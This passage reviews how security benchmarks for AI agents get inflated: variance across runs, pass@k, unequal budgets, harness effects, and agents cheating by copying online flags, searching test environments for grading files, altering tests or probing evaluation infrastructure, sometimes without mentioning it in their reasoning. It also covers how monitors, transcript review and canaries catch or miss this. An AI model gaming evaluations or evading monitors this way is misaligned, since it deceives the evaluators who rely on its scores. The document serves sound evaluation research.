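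One DRL agent trained on accurate alerts, and the other with 1% of alerts false and 1% missing. The researchers compared both agents with a rule that responded to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading security logs. The "guided" attacker headed for one target, while the "exploratory" one attacked more widely. The table gives average costs (lower is better) with simulated employees using the network.

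| Defender | Guided: total cost | Guided: cost of attack | Exploratory: total cost | Exploratory: cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 9,525 | 1,479 | 12,157 | 2,050 |
| DRL, accurate alerts in training | 13,205 | 1,435 | 14,270 | 1,815 |
| DRL, some wrong alerts in training | 5,812 | 1,655 | 8,597 | 3,032 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,141 | 2,875 | 1,806 |

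The agent trained on accurate alerts was very good at stopping the attacker, but it shut down so much of the network that its total cost was higher than that of doing nothing, with or without active employees. Nyberg and colleagues write in their abstract that the DRL agents were more efficient overall than the simple rule, but only the agent trained with wrong alerts was. The agent trained on accurate alerts had a higher total cost than the rule in every condition.

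Adding simulated employees raised the three active defenders' costs against the guided attacker by 80% to 109%, mainly because the defenders reacted to harmless activity. When employees were active, about 3.3% of possible alerts were false at each step, more than three times the rate in the better agent's training. A simulator with too few false alarms can therefore reward a defender for reacting to everything, which would do serious harm in a working company.

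Against the exploratory attacker, the better DRL agent had lower costs than no defender, but its results varied widely and each condition had only about seven or eight games, so the difference could be due to chance. The human defenders had by far the lowest costs against that attacker, but only two of them faced it. The other three faced the guided attacker and did about as well as no defender.

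The ranking also depends on the penalty for downtime. With employees present, the penalty for a successful attack would have to be about 3.4 times as high before the better DRL agent beat doing nothing against the guided attacker. A hospital and a weapons laboratory might reasonably choose very different penalties, so such agents could still be useful on some networks. But the results show that blocking an attack in a simulator is poor evidence that a defender will be worth having on a busy network.

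Other evidence on transfer is thinner. Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to a more realistic system of virtual machines and physical hardware, with some success but only after considerable engineering work. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) moved attacking agents between simulators without retraining them. Policies that had won 60.5% of games in their original simulator won 45.2% in another, though some kept their full performance when the two simulators were very similar. On emulated machines, the transferred agents chose actions much like those of agents trained there, but similar behaviour doesn't establish equal success, and the result may not apply to defenders.

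Another way to narrow the gap is to train on realistic machines from the start. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender that learns in an emulated company network with real software and simulated employees. Collecting experience there is slow, so the agent learns mostly from imagined games generated by a model it has built from a smaller number of interactions with the emulated network. The paper calls this an "operational network", but it has no real attackers or users, so success there would still leave the defender untested on a working company's network.

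## Too few runs, selected results and missing settings

An agent trained or tested twice under identical conditions will often get two different scores. This noise can make a single score too high or too low. If researchers run the agent several times and report only the best result, they will probably overstate its performance.

### Why two training runs produce different agents

A DRL agent starts with random neural network weights and tries actions partly at random to find out which ones earn rewards. It learns from the experience it collects, so early luck can have lasting effects. For example, a network defender that happens to do well by restoring machines in its first few games may keep restoring them constantly and learn little about its other options. A second run of the same code could end with a very different policy.

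Link, an agent that looks for cross-site scripting flaws, shows how large these differences can be. The confidence interval for its original version, 59.4% to 90.9% over 20 runs, implies a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of about 34 percentage points. Since no run can score above 100%, some runs must have found fewer than 40% of the flaws. A team that trained Link only once could have reported a score below 40% or one close to 100%.

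### The MiniCAGE training experiment

McFadden and colleagues trained MiniCAGE defenders with the PPO algorithm under four settings, with 20 runs per setting and 2.5 million steps per run. The first setting used the default hyperparameters (values chosen before training begins) of a popular software library. Each of the other three changed only one hyperparameter: the learning rate (how much each update alters the network), the discount factor, or the clipping limit, which stops PPO from changing its policy too much at once.

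Changing a single hyperparameter drastically affected the final score, so other researchers have little chance of reproducing a result if the paper names the algorithm but not its hyperparameters. Missing settings can also hide an unfair comparison. If a team carefully tunes its own agent but trains the baseline with default values, much of its agent's lead may come from the tuning. Readers can't check for this unless the paper describes how the team chose the settings for both.

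Defenders trained with two of the four settings levelled off between 2.0 and 2.5 million steps. The other two, one with an altered learning rate and one with an altered discount factor, were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have changed the ranking. Stopping too early can also inflate an agent's lead over a baseline that needed more time.

The experiment also shows how a lucky run could mislead. At 500,000 steps, the altered learning rate would have looked like the second-best setting if judged only by the upper end of its confidence interval, although its average was lower. That upper end is a statistical bound, but a single run could easily score as high. With 20 runs, a 95% interval extends about 0.47 standard deviations either side of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in three will score above the upper end.

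### How many training runs are enough

The margin of error for an average over n runs is:

margin = t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier that falls from 2.78 for five runs to about 2.01 for 50. The last column of the table applies the formula to an agent as variable as Link.

| Training runs | 95% margin, in standard deviations | 95% margin if s is 34 points |
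|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 42 points |
| 20 | 0.47 | 16 points |
| 50 | 0.28 | 10 points |

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five runs can show that a method is unstable or that one method is far better than another. Twenty usually give a reasonable estimate of the average, but complex environments may need 50 for a reliable confidence interval. The team also recommends reporting how badly the worst runs did, which matters to a company that will install only one trained defender.

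### Why attempts by the same LLM agent diverge

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The websites and tools an agent uses may also respond differently from one attempt to the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that small early differences can grow into very different outcomes.

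*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. The study tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

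Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, didn't remove the variation. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

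Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of each agent a researcher needs to detect a real difference. With the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and d is the difference to detect. For their median s of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Security benchmarks are often much smaller. On 40 similar tasks, s would be about 5.3 points, so detecting a two-point improvement would take about 110 runs of each agent, and five would be enough to detect a ten-point improvement.

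Few researchers make that many runs. Happe and Cito list the number of runs for 14 of the 18 penetration-testing systems they reviewed. The median was five, the maximum was ten, and two systems had only one run.

### Success in any of several attempts

Many benchmarks give an agent several attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

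pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts, is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A paper that compared this figure with another agent's 10% from single attempts would make its own agent look nearly three times as good, even if the two were identical.

A reader can't use the formula to convert one measure into the other, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 10% on both measures. For independent attempts with an average success rate of 10%, pass@3 can be anywhere from 10% to 27.1%. On CVE-Bench, the basic Kimi-K2.5 agent averaged 18.3% per attempt in the zero-day setting, but it solved only 20.0% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts. The formula, which assumes that every task is equally hard, gives 96%.

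Pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts have little consequence and the user can recognise a success, as when an attacker can try an exploit repeatedly without being noticed. Pass@k is a poor measure of an attack that a defender would stop after the first failure, or of a defender that has only one chance to respond to an intrusion.

For those cases, the average success rate of single attempts is more useful, as is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Each figure measures something different, so comparisons between agents need to use the same one.

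### Margins of error on small benchmarks

The choice of tasks adds a further source of luck. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an agent that succeeds on 50% of 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same 40 tasks makes the score on those tasks more precise, but doesn't show whether another 40 would have been easier.

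The formula is unreliable on small benchmarks, as *Position* (2025) warns of such methods. It gives a margin of error of zero for an agent that solves none of 40 tasks, even though an agent with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 40 about one time in 18.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives margins for a comparison on 39 Cybench challenges, most of them attempted three times. It estimates each margin by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random sets of challenges from the benchmark and recalculating the score. It also limits how much each attempt can spend on the model. The last column shows the score when every attempt that cost more than $0.80 counts as a failure.

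| Model | Spending limit | Score | 95% interval | Score at $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.0% | 87.2 to 99.2% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.3% | 76.9 to 94.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 74.4% | 61.5 to 86.3% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 29.8 to 57.9% | 43.9% |

The interval for DeepSeek v4 Pro extends about 14 points either side of its score, close to what the formula gives for a score near 50%. GPT-5.5 was probably better than DeepSeek v4 Flash on challenges of this kind, even though their intervals overlap. Both models attempted the same challenges, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. When Kassianik and colleagues compared the two models challenge by challenge, GPT-5.5 led by 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4, so the size of its lead is very uncertain.

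Al-Kaswan and colleagues also made three attempts per challenge, testing ten models on ten challenges. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints, with a published range of 29% to 44%. The next four models averaged 20% to 22%, and their ranges overlapped. The top model's range was above all the others, so its lead on these challenges is fairly convincing, but the order of the next four could easily be due to chance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little variation between runs in their pilot tests, though they acknowledge that three attempts are a small sample. Ten challenges are also too few to show that the same model would lead on a different set.

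### Unequal budgets

The spending limits in the Cybench comparison also affect its results. Opus 4.8 beat DeepSeek v4 Pro by 30.5 points, but its limit of $2.10 per attempt was nearly three times as high. With a limit of $0.80, Opus would have led by only 11.7 points. The agents didn't know their limits, so Opus would probably have behaved much the same under the lower one. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from the higher limit, although nobody knows how DeepSeek v4 Pro would have done with $2.10.

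A tight limit can also make every agent look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five attempts by each of ten models at 71 CTF challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' success rates were still rising at that limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts under the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the $3 limit in *CTFusion* may well have ended some promising attempts early.

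The token budget matters most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can hide progress even when it is the same for every model.

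Giving agents more steps doesn't always help. Al-Kaswan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 60 steps, and several models used nearly all 60. But the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, so a higher limit might have changed little.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. The rules for spending that budget also need to be the same. Ten dollars can buy one long attempt or five short ones. An agent can keep trying if the grader tells it that its answer is wrong, but without that feedback it may stop at its first mistake. Only half of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed reported any limit on the length of an attempt, and those limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from ten minutes to 48 hours.

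### Different harnesses, settings and model versions

The choice of harness can affect which model appears better. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models, DeepSWE-preview and the larger Devstral-2, in two harnesses. In the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the models scored almost the same, at 34.4% and 34.9% respectively. In a simpler harness that neither model had trained with, Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, about twice DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%.

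In the simpler harness, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2 started at only 0.2, and lowering its temperature to zero made almost no difference. Giving every model the same settings and prompt doesn't guarantee a fair test, because they may suit one model better than another. Al-Kaswan and colleagues accept this limitation so that they can use a common framework.

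Even the exact model name may not be enough to identify what a researcher tested. In the first test by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the Cybench challenges, mostly because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%. Verification may not explain the whole rise, since other conditions may also have changed. But a rival model that scored 80% would have had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and no lead by the end of the month.

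### Reporting only the best result

Reporting only the best of several runs inflates an agent's score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, independently in every run. The score from a single run will be too high about as often as it is too low. If a team reports the best of five runs, the expected score is about 59%, and with the best of 20 it is about 65%. The inflation is smaller if the agent solves mostly the same tasks every time, because its scores then vary less between runs.

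The same thing happens when a team tries 20 prompts or training settings on the test tasks and reports the best one. Some of the improvement may be real, but part of it is probably luck. Selection can also happen across a field, if researchers publish the agents that beat an earlier record and abandon those that don't. Published scores may then be too high on average even if every team reports its own runs honestly.

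Reporting only the highest-scoring run can also favor runs affected by other evaluation errors. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Only 10 of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the rules on data use, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. In a security test, the highest-scoring run may likewise be one in which the agent found a published flag or a loophole in the grader.

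The same experiment shows that picking the best of several attempts can be legitimate. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the runs that broke the rules, chose the best of three remaining programs on one set of flights, and measured it on another. The chosen program was reliably better than one from a single attempt, so a user who can make three attempts benefits from doing so. But three runs were too few to rank the agents. When the researchers compared agents on the average of three runs each, the weaker one ranked higher 28% to 44% of the time.

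## How evaluators find these errors

Evaluators can rarely tell from a score alone whether it is inflated. An agent that solved 20 of 40 tasks may have exploited the intended flaws, copied flags from the internet or crashed the servers. To find out, evaluators mainly compare the agent with simpler ones, change the test conditions or examine what the agent did.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
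|---|---|---|
| Run a random or do-nothing agent | Points that take no skill to earn | Shortcuts that only a capable agent would find |
| Compare the benchmark with a list of known faults, such as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Common faults in tasks and graders | Faults that nobody has listed |
| Use new tasks or live competitions | Reliance on published answers | Grader faults that old and new tasks share |
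| Change the simulated opponent, network or rules | Skills that work only under the training conditions | Weakness against opponents that nobody has simulated |
| Read transcripts | Copied answers, unintended routes, broken tools | A remembered solution that looks like fresh reasoning |
| Plant canary strings | Exposure to particular files | Copies of the same material without the string |

Transcript review and canary strings are mainly useful for LLM agents, since a typical DRL agent can't produce written explanations of its actions and hasn't been trained on documents.

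### CAISI's review of transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and spot checks easily miss rare behaviour. CAISI found successful cheating with online answers in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts. At that rate, an evaluator who reads 100 transcripts at random has a 74% chance of seeing no case. CAISI therefore had language models read the transcripts and people check what the models flagged. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI developed this system.

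CAISI first had its reviewing models flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the criteria. False alarms take some time to read, but a kind of cheating that the models never flag may never be added to the criteria. The models also gave message numbers so that people could find the relevant passage quickly, and CAISI saved the human verdicts to test later versions of the system.

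This reading helped CAISI write a rubric for each benchmark. According to NIST, the rubric lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what not to, and has an "other" category for any that aren't listed. Reviewing models also mark whether the cheating led directly to a pass, because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise the score.

Several models reviewed each transcript independently. When they disagreed, CAISI looked for unclear wording in the rubric. The finished system still combines their verdicts, which reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes but not of mistakes that all the models make.

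The reviewing models also needed more context. They often couldn't determine from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the result. They also misclassified legitimate solutions as shortcuts, especially in CTF challenges, where designers hide flags in many different ways. CAISI reports that the reviews became significantly more reliable when it supplied the intended solutions, though it doesn't say by how much.

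Finally, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This matters because when cheating is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the reviewing model is fairly accurate. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the model finds all 30 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 130 transcripts, and fewer than a quarter of them will contain cheating.

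Hamin and Edelman report that agents passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. This is a share of all attempts, so counting those passes as failures would lower the average success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Cheating may have inflated the rate by less than that, since some of those agents might have succeeded with the intended attack if they hadn't cheated. CAISI gives no separate rate for each model.

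### Cheating that reviewers miss

CAISI warns that its system may still have missed some cases. Human confirmation removes false alarms, but it doesn't find cases in transcripts that the reviewing models never flagged.

In their audit of Cybench, Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did well on short transcripts but overlooked signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study had about 111 messages. They noticed the problem only after reading several hundred transcripts by hand, and then added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. When the program and the model disagreed, the model reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases. The team didn't measure the model's accuracy on their own data beforehand, so nobody knows how many cases the full process still missed.

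AISI estimated how often its automated monitor misses cheating by testing it on cases that people had already found by hand. The estimate can't account for kinds of cheating that people also overlook, and AISI treats its published rates as lower bounds.

A better check is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag, as recommended by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. If an evaluator reads n such transcripts and finds no cheating, the share that contain cheating could still plausibly be as high as:

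3 / n

If someone reads 100 transcripts and finds no cheating that the reviewer missed, the rate of missed cheating could still be as high as 3%, or 1% after 300 transcripts. If the reviewer has flagged genuine cheating in only 0.3% of transcripts, the true rate could therefore be about four times as high, even after 300 clean readings.

Evaluators cannot rely on an agent's own account to find cheating. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a reviewer needs the record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

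Reviewers also tend to find the kind of error they look for. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline section of τ-bench. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often, and eventually found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This method was well suited to finding errors that lowered scores, but much less likely to reveal errors that raised them, such as the one Zhu and colleagues had found in the same section, where an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

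### Clearer rules and restricted internet access

CAISI's review showed that its own instructions were partly responsible. Its Cybench instructions didn't prohibit agents from looking up flags or walkthroughs, and its CVE-Bench instructions didn't require them to use the listed vulnerability. One CVE-Bench rule was too strict because it prohibited looking up any further information, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the application's source code, as a human researcher might.

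Under the new CVE-Bench rules, an agent may download and study the source code but may not look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits. It fails if it causes the required damage without exploiting the flaw, such as by overloading the server. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in transcript review, presumably because the reviewing models had a more definite standard to apply.

CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access. In security tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because it had seen agents use the internet legitimately for software packages and documentation. This compromise needs care, because one agent in the experiment by Lee and colleagues got access to every flag in a benchmark by installing a software package.

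Evaluators also need to enforce the rules, or agents that ignore them may outscore agents that follow them. If rule-breaking runs are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding them after the test. If they are common, it suggests adding a language model to the grader to fail them automatically.

CAISI hasn't reported how much cheating these changes prevented. The best evidence on written rules comes from Kouremetis and colleagues, whose agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no rule, 18.6% with a simple rule and 8.5% with a stern one. The stern rule reduced attempts that involved looking online for answers from 161 to 25, but attempts that involved searching the test environment for flags or grading files rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the rule reduced this kind of cheating. In seven attempts under the stern rule, the agent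 referred to the rule and then broke it.

### How to score a run that broke the rules

An evaluator who finds cheating still has to decide what score to report, and the decision can matter a lot. In the same study, GPT-5.4 passed ten of 23 challenges when there was no rule against cheating, but eight of those passes showed signs of cheating. The model also tried to cheat on five challenges that it failed.

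| Treatment | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| Count every pass | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Count passes with signs of cheating as failures | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Discard every attempt with signs of cheating | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Run the test again with the simple rule and count only clean passes | 9 of 23 (39%) |

The new run is the best evidence of what the model can do without cheating. Even allowing for chance differences between runs, counting the eight passes as failures greatly understated its ability. Discarding the attempts in which an agent cheated gives a reliable score only if the agent would otherwise have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which may not hold because agents may be more likely to cheat on tasks they find hard.

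METR (2026) also had to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheated, on a set of software tasks that weren't specifically about security. It was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours but left no results for several of the most informative long tasks, so the plausible range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

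### Canary strings in training data

According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, the researchers behind BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, pioneered canary strings in 2022 so that developers could filter benchmark tasks out of training data. A canary string is very unlikely to appear anywhere by coincidence, so if a model reproduces one, its training data probably included at least one document containing that string.

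Canary strings have turned up in the output of GPT-4 and several Claude models, and more recently of Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't prove that a model memorised any test answers, because blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes quote the BIG-bench string and other benchmarks have copied it into their own canary strings. Google removes text that contains benchmark questions instead of filtering on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers this a stronger filter because it also catches copies without the string. The original poster thinks it is weaker and would like developers to use both.

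Neither filter helps if a developer wants its model to see the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings depend on the cooperation of the people who train the model.

A canary can also provide statistical evidence that a model trained on a particular text. Suppose a benchmark's designers pick one string at random from 1,000 candidates and publish only that one. They later rank all 1,000 by how familiar they seem to the model. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to appear at any position, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. In general, for the top k of N candidates:

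false-positive rate = k / N

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains why a canary must be chosen at random. Researchers often compare a model's behaviour on documents from before and after its training cutoff, but older and newer documents also differ in topic and style. A random canary avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the model remembers the solutions or how much they raised its score.

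Designers can also use canary strings to detect leaks of private tasks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and in every private task. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the designers conclude that the private tasks leaked. That lack of access would be hard to establish, since anyone can copy a public file. Using different strings for the public files and the private tasks would make the source much clearer.

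### Canary strings during the test

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose also using canaries to detect agents that look where they shouldn't during a test. The evaluator hides random strings in places an agent has no legitimate reason to read, such as a folder containing the answers. If one of the strings appears in the agent's output, the agent has read that material, and the evaluator shouldn't trust its score.

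Such a canary would miss an agent that read the answers but never repeated the string. It could also produce a false alarm if an agent printed many files while looking for something legitimate, so a reviewer would still need to read the transcript. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend this use but don't report a trial of it, so its error rates are unknown.

### The skill that can defeat the test

They argue more broadly that security tests are unusually easy to undermine because cheating and competence are "expressions of the same underlying capability". A security agent that breaks into the grader has used much the same skill that the test is supposed to measure, whereas a translation model that finds the answer sheet has shown nothing about its ability to translate.

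Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. A benchmark runs on ordinary computers, which have flaws of their own. If the task is to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library, the agent may find it easier to escape from its container, the isolated space in which it runs, and read the answer. They add that an evaluator can't rely on the agent's training to keep it from cheating, because it has to think like an attacker to do the task.

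AISI and Kouremetis et al. found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. More capable agents may still succeed more often when they do try. CAISI found only a few cases of successful online cheating on Cybench, all by two of the more capable models in its logs. These cases are consistent with that possibility but are too few to establish a trend.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent should not get the point for breaking into the grader, even if doing so takes real skill. A benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist. An agent's ability to escape from a container, for example, is poor evidence that it can find flaws in cryptographic libraries.

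### Proposals and tested practice

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose several protections, some of which evaluators already use.

One safeguard is to isolate the answers and the grader from the agent. This can work. CAISI found agents that altered the tests in a software benchmark, but they gained nothing because the grader restored the original tests before scoring. Isolation can also fail if it is set up incorrectly. OpenAI reported that a configuration error gave models access to the public internet during a CTF evaluation by Irregular, an outside testing company that had meant to block that access.

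Another proposal is to test a benchmark before using it by telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't compromise the environment within the budget but can solve the tasks for less, a good score is more likely to reflect real ability. In audits that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, agents achieved near-perfect scores on well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks. These audits show that deliberate attacks can expose weaknesses, but they don't show that a benchmark is safe if it survives a $10,000 attack. A newer model might break it for $100, so the evaluator would have to repeat the attack as models improve.

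Abdelnabi and colleagues also want benchmarks to change with the software and threats they represent, much as a consumer price index changes with what people buy. Some already do, such as *LiveCVEBench* from HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology, which keeps adding vulnerabilities for agents to repair that became public after the models' training cutoffs. This reduces the risk of training-data contamination, but not of solution contamination. A more speculative proposal is to have agents create the new tasks, but this could favour models that share the task-writing agent's tendencies.

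Finally, they propose monitoring the run from outside the agent's environment and recording the files the agent opens, the tools it uses and the programs it writes. This could reveal errors that a grader would miss. For example, an agent might write a faulty test program, see it crash and report a flaw in the target. A grader that checks only for a crash would accept the report, even though a bug in the agent's own program caused the crash.

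Outside monitoring has already detected serious security incidents. During a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. In July 2026, AISI's monitoring also flagged data leaving another of its testing systems. However, nobody has published a comparison of how many inflated scores monitoring and transcript review each find.

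### Security scores that changed after review

Reviews of security evaluations have both raised and lowered published scores. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, Giovanni Gatti (2026) tested models on repairing flaws. The benchmark is called CVE-Bench but is separate from the one of the same name built by Zhu and colleagues. Gatti later found that five of the tests rejected valid repairs. Correcting these tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between model families became statistically significant.

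Compagna reports that Endor Labs' first results for several new models looked strong, especially for Claude Opus 4.8, but a deeper review found that leaked files and remembered patches had inflated some of the scores.

Developers seldom report checking their own security results for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues examined documents from the four developers in their study that evaluate cybersecurity skills (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found none that reported checking the cybersecurity results this way. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but didn't describe a similar check for its security scores. The finding doesn't hold for every document these companies have published, since OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex described two unintended shortcuts in its network tests and gave the results obtained after fixing them.

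### What better checks cost

Stricter tests can make capable agents look weaker. Gatti left out command-line access because it gave agents too many ways to search for solutions. Gatti acknowledges that this may have handicapped some models. According to AISI, checking for cheating also delays its results and could make some of them unusable.

Live tasks are hard to reproduce because the software changes and solutions soon appear online. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of tasks to compare results over time with a changing set to test agents on recent problems.

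Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench contains private tasks, so other researchers can't fully verify its 4.8% figure. Public transcripts make outside checks much easier. When users of SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, discovered that agents could see future changes to the code, they could use the published transcripts to check how this had affected the leaderboard.

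Published solutions and transcripts can also contaminate later tests. The write-ups that made CAISI's reviewing models more reliable could also help an agent cheat, and a transcript of a successful attack contains most of the answer. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request and publishing transcripts for a representative part of the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts that developers don't want to publish.
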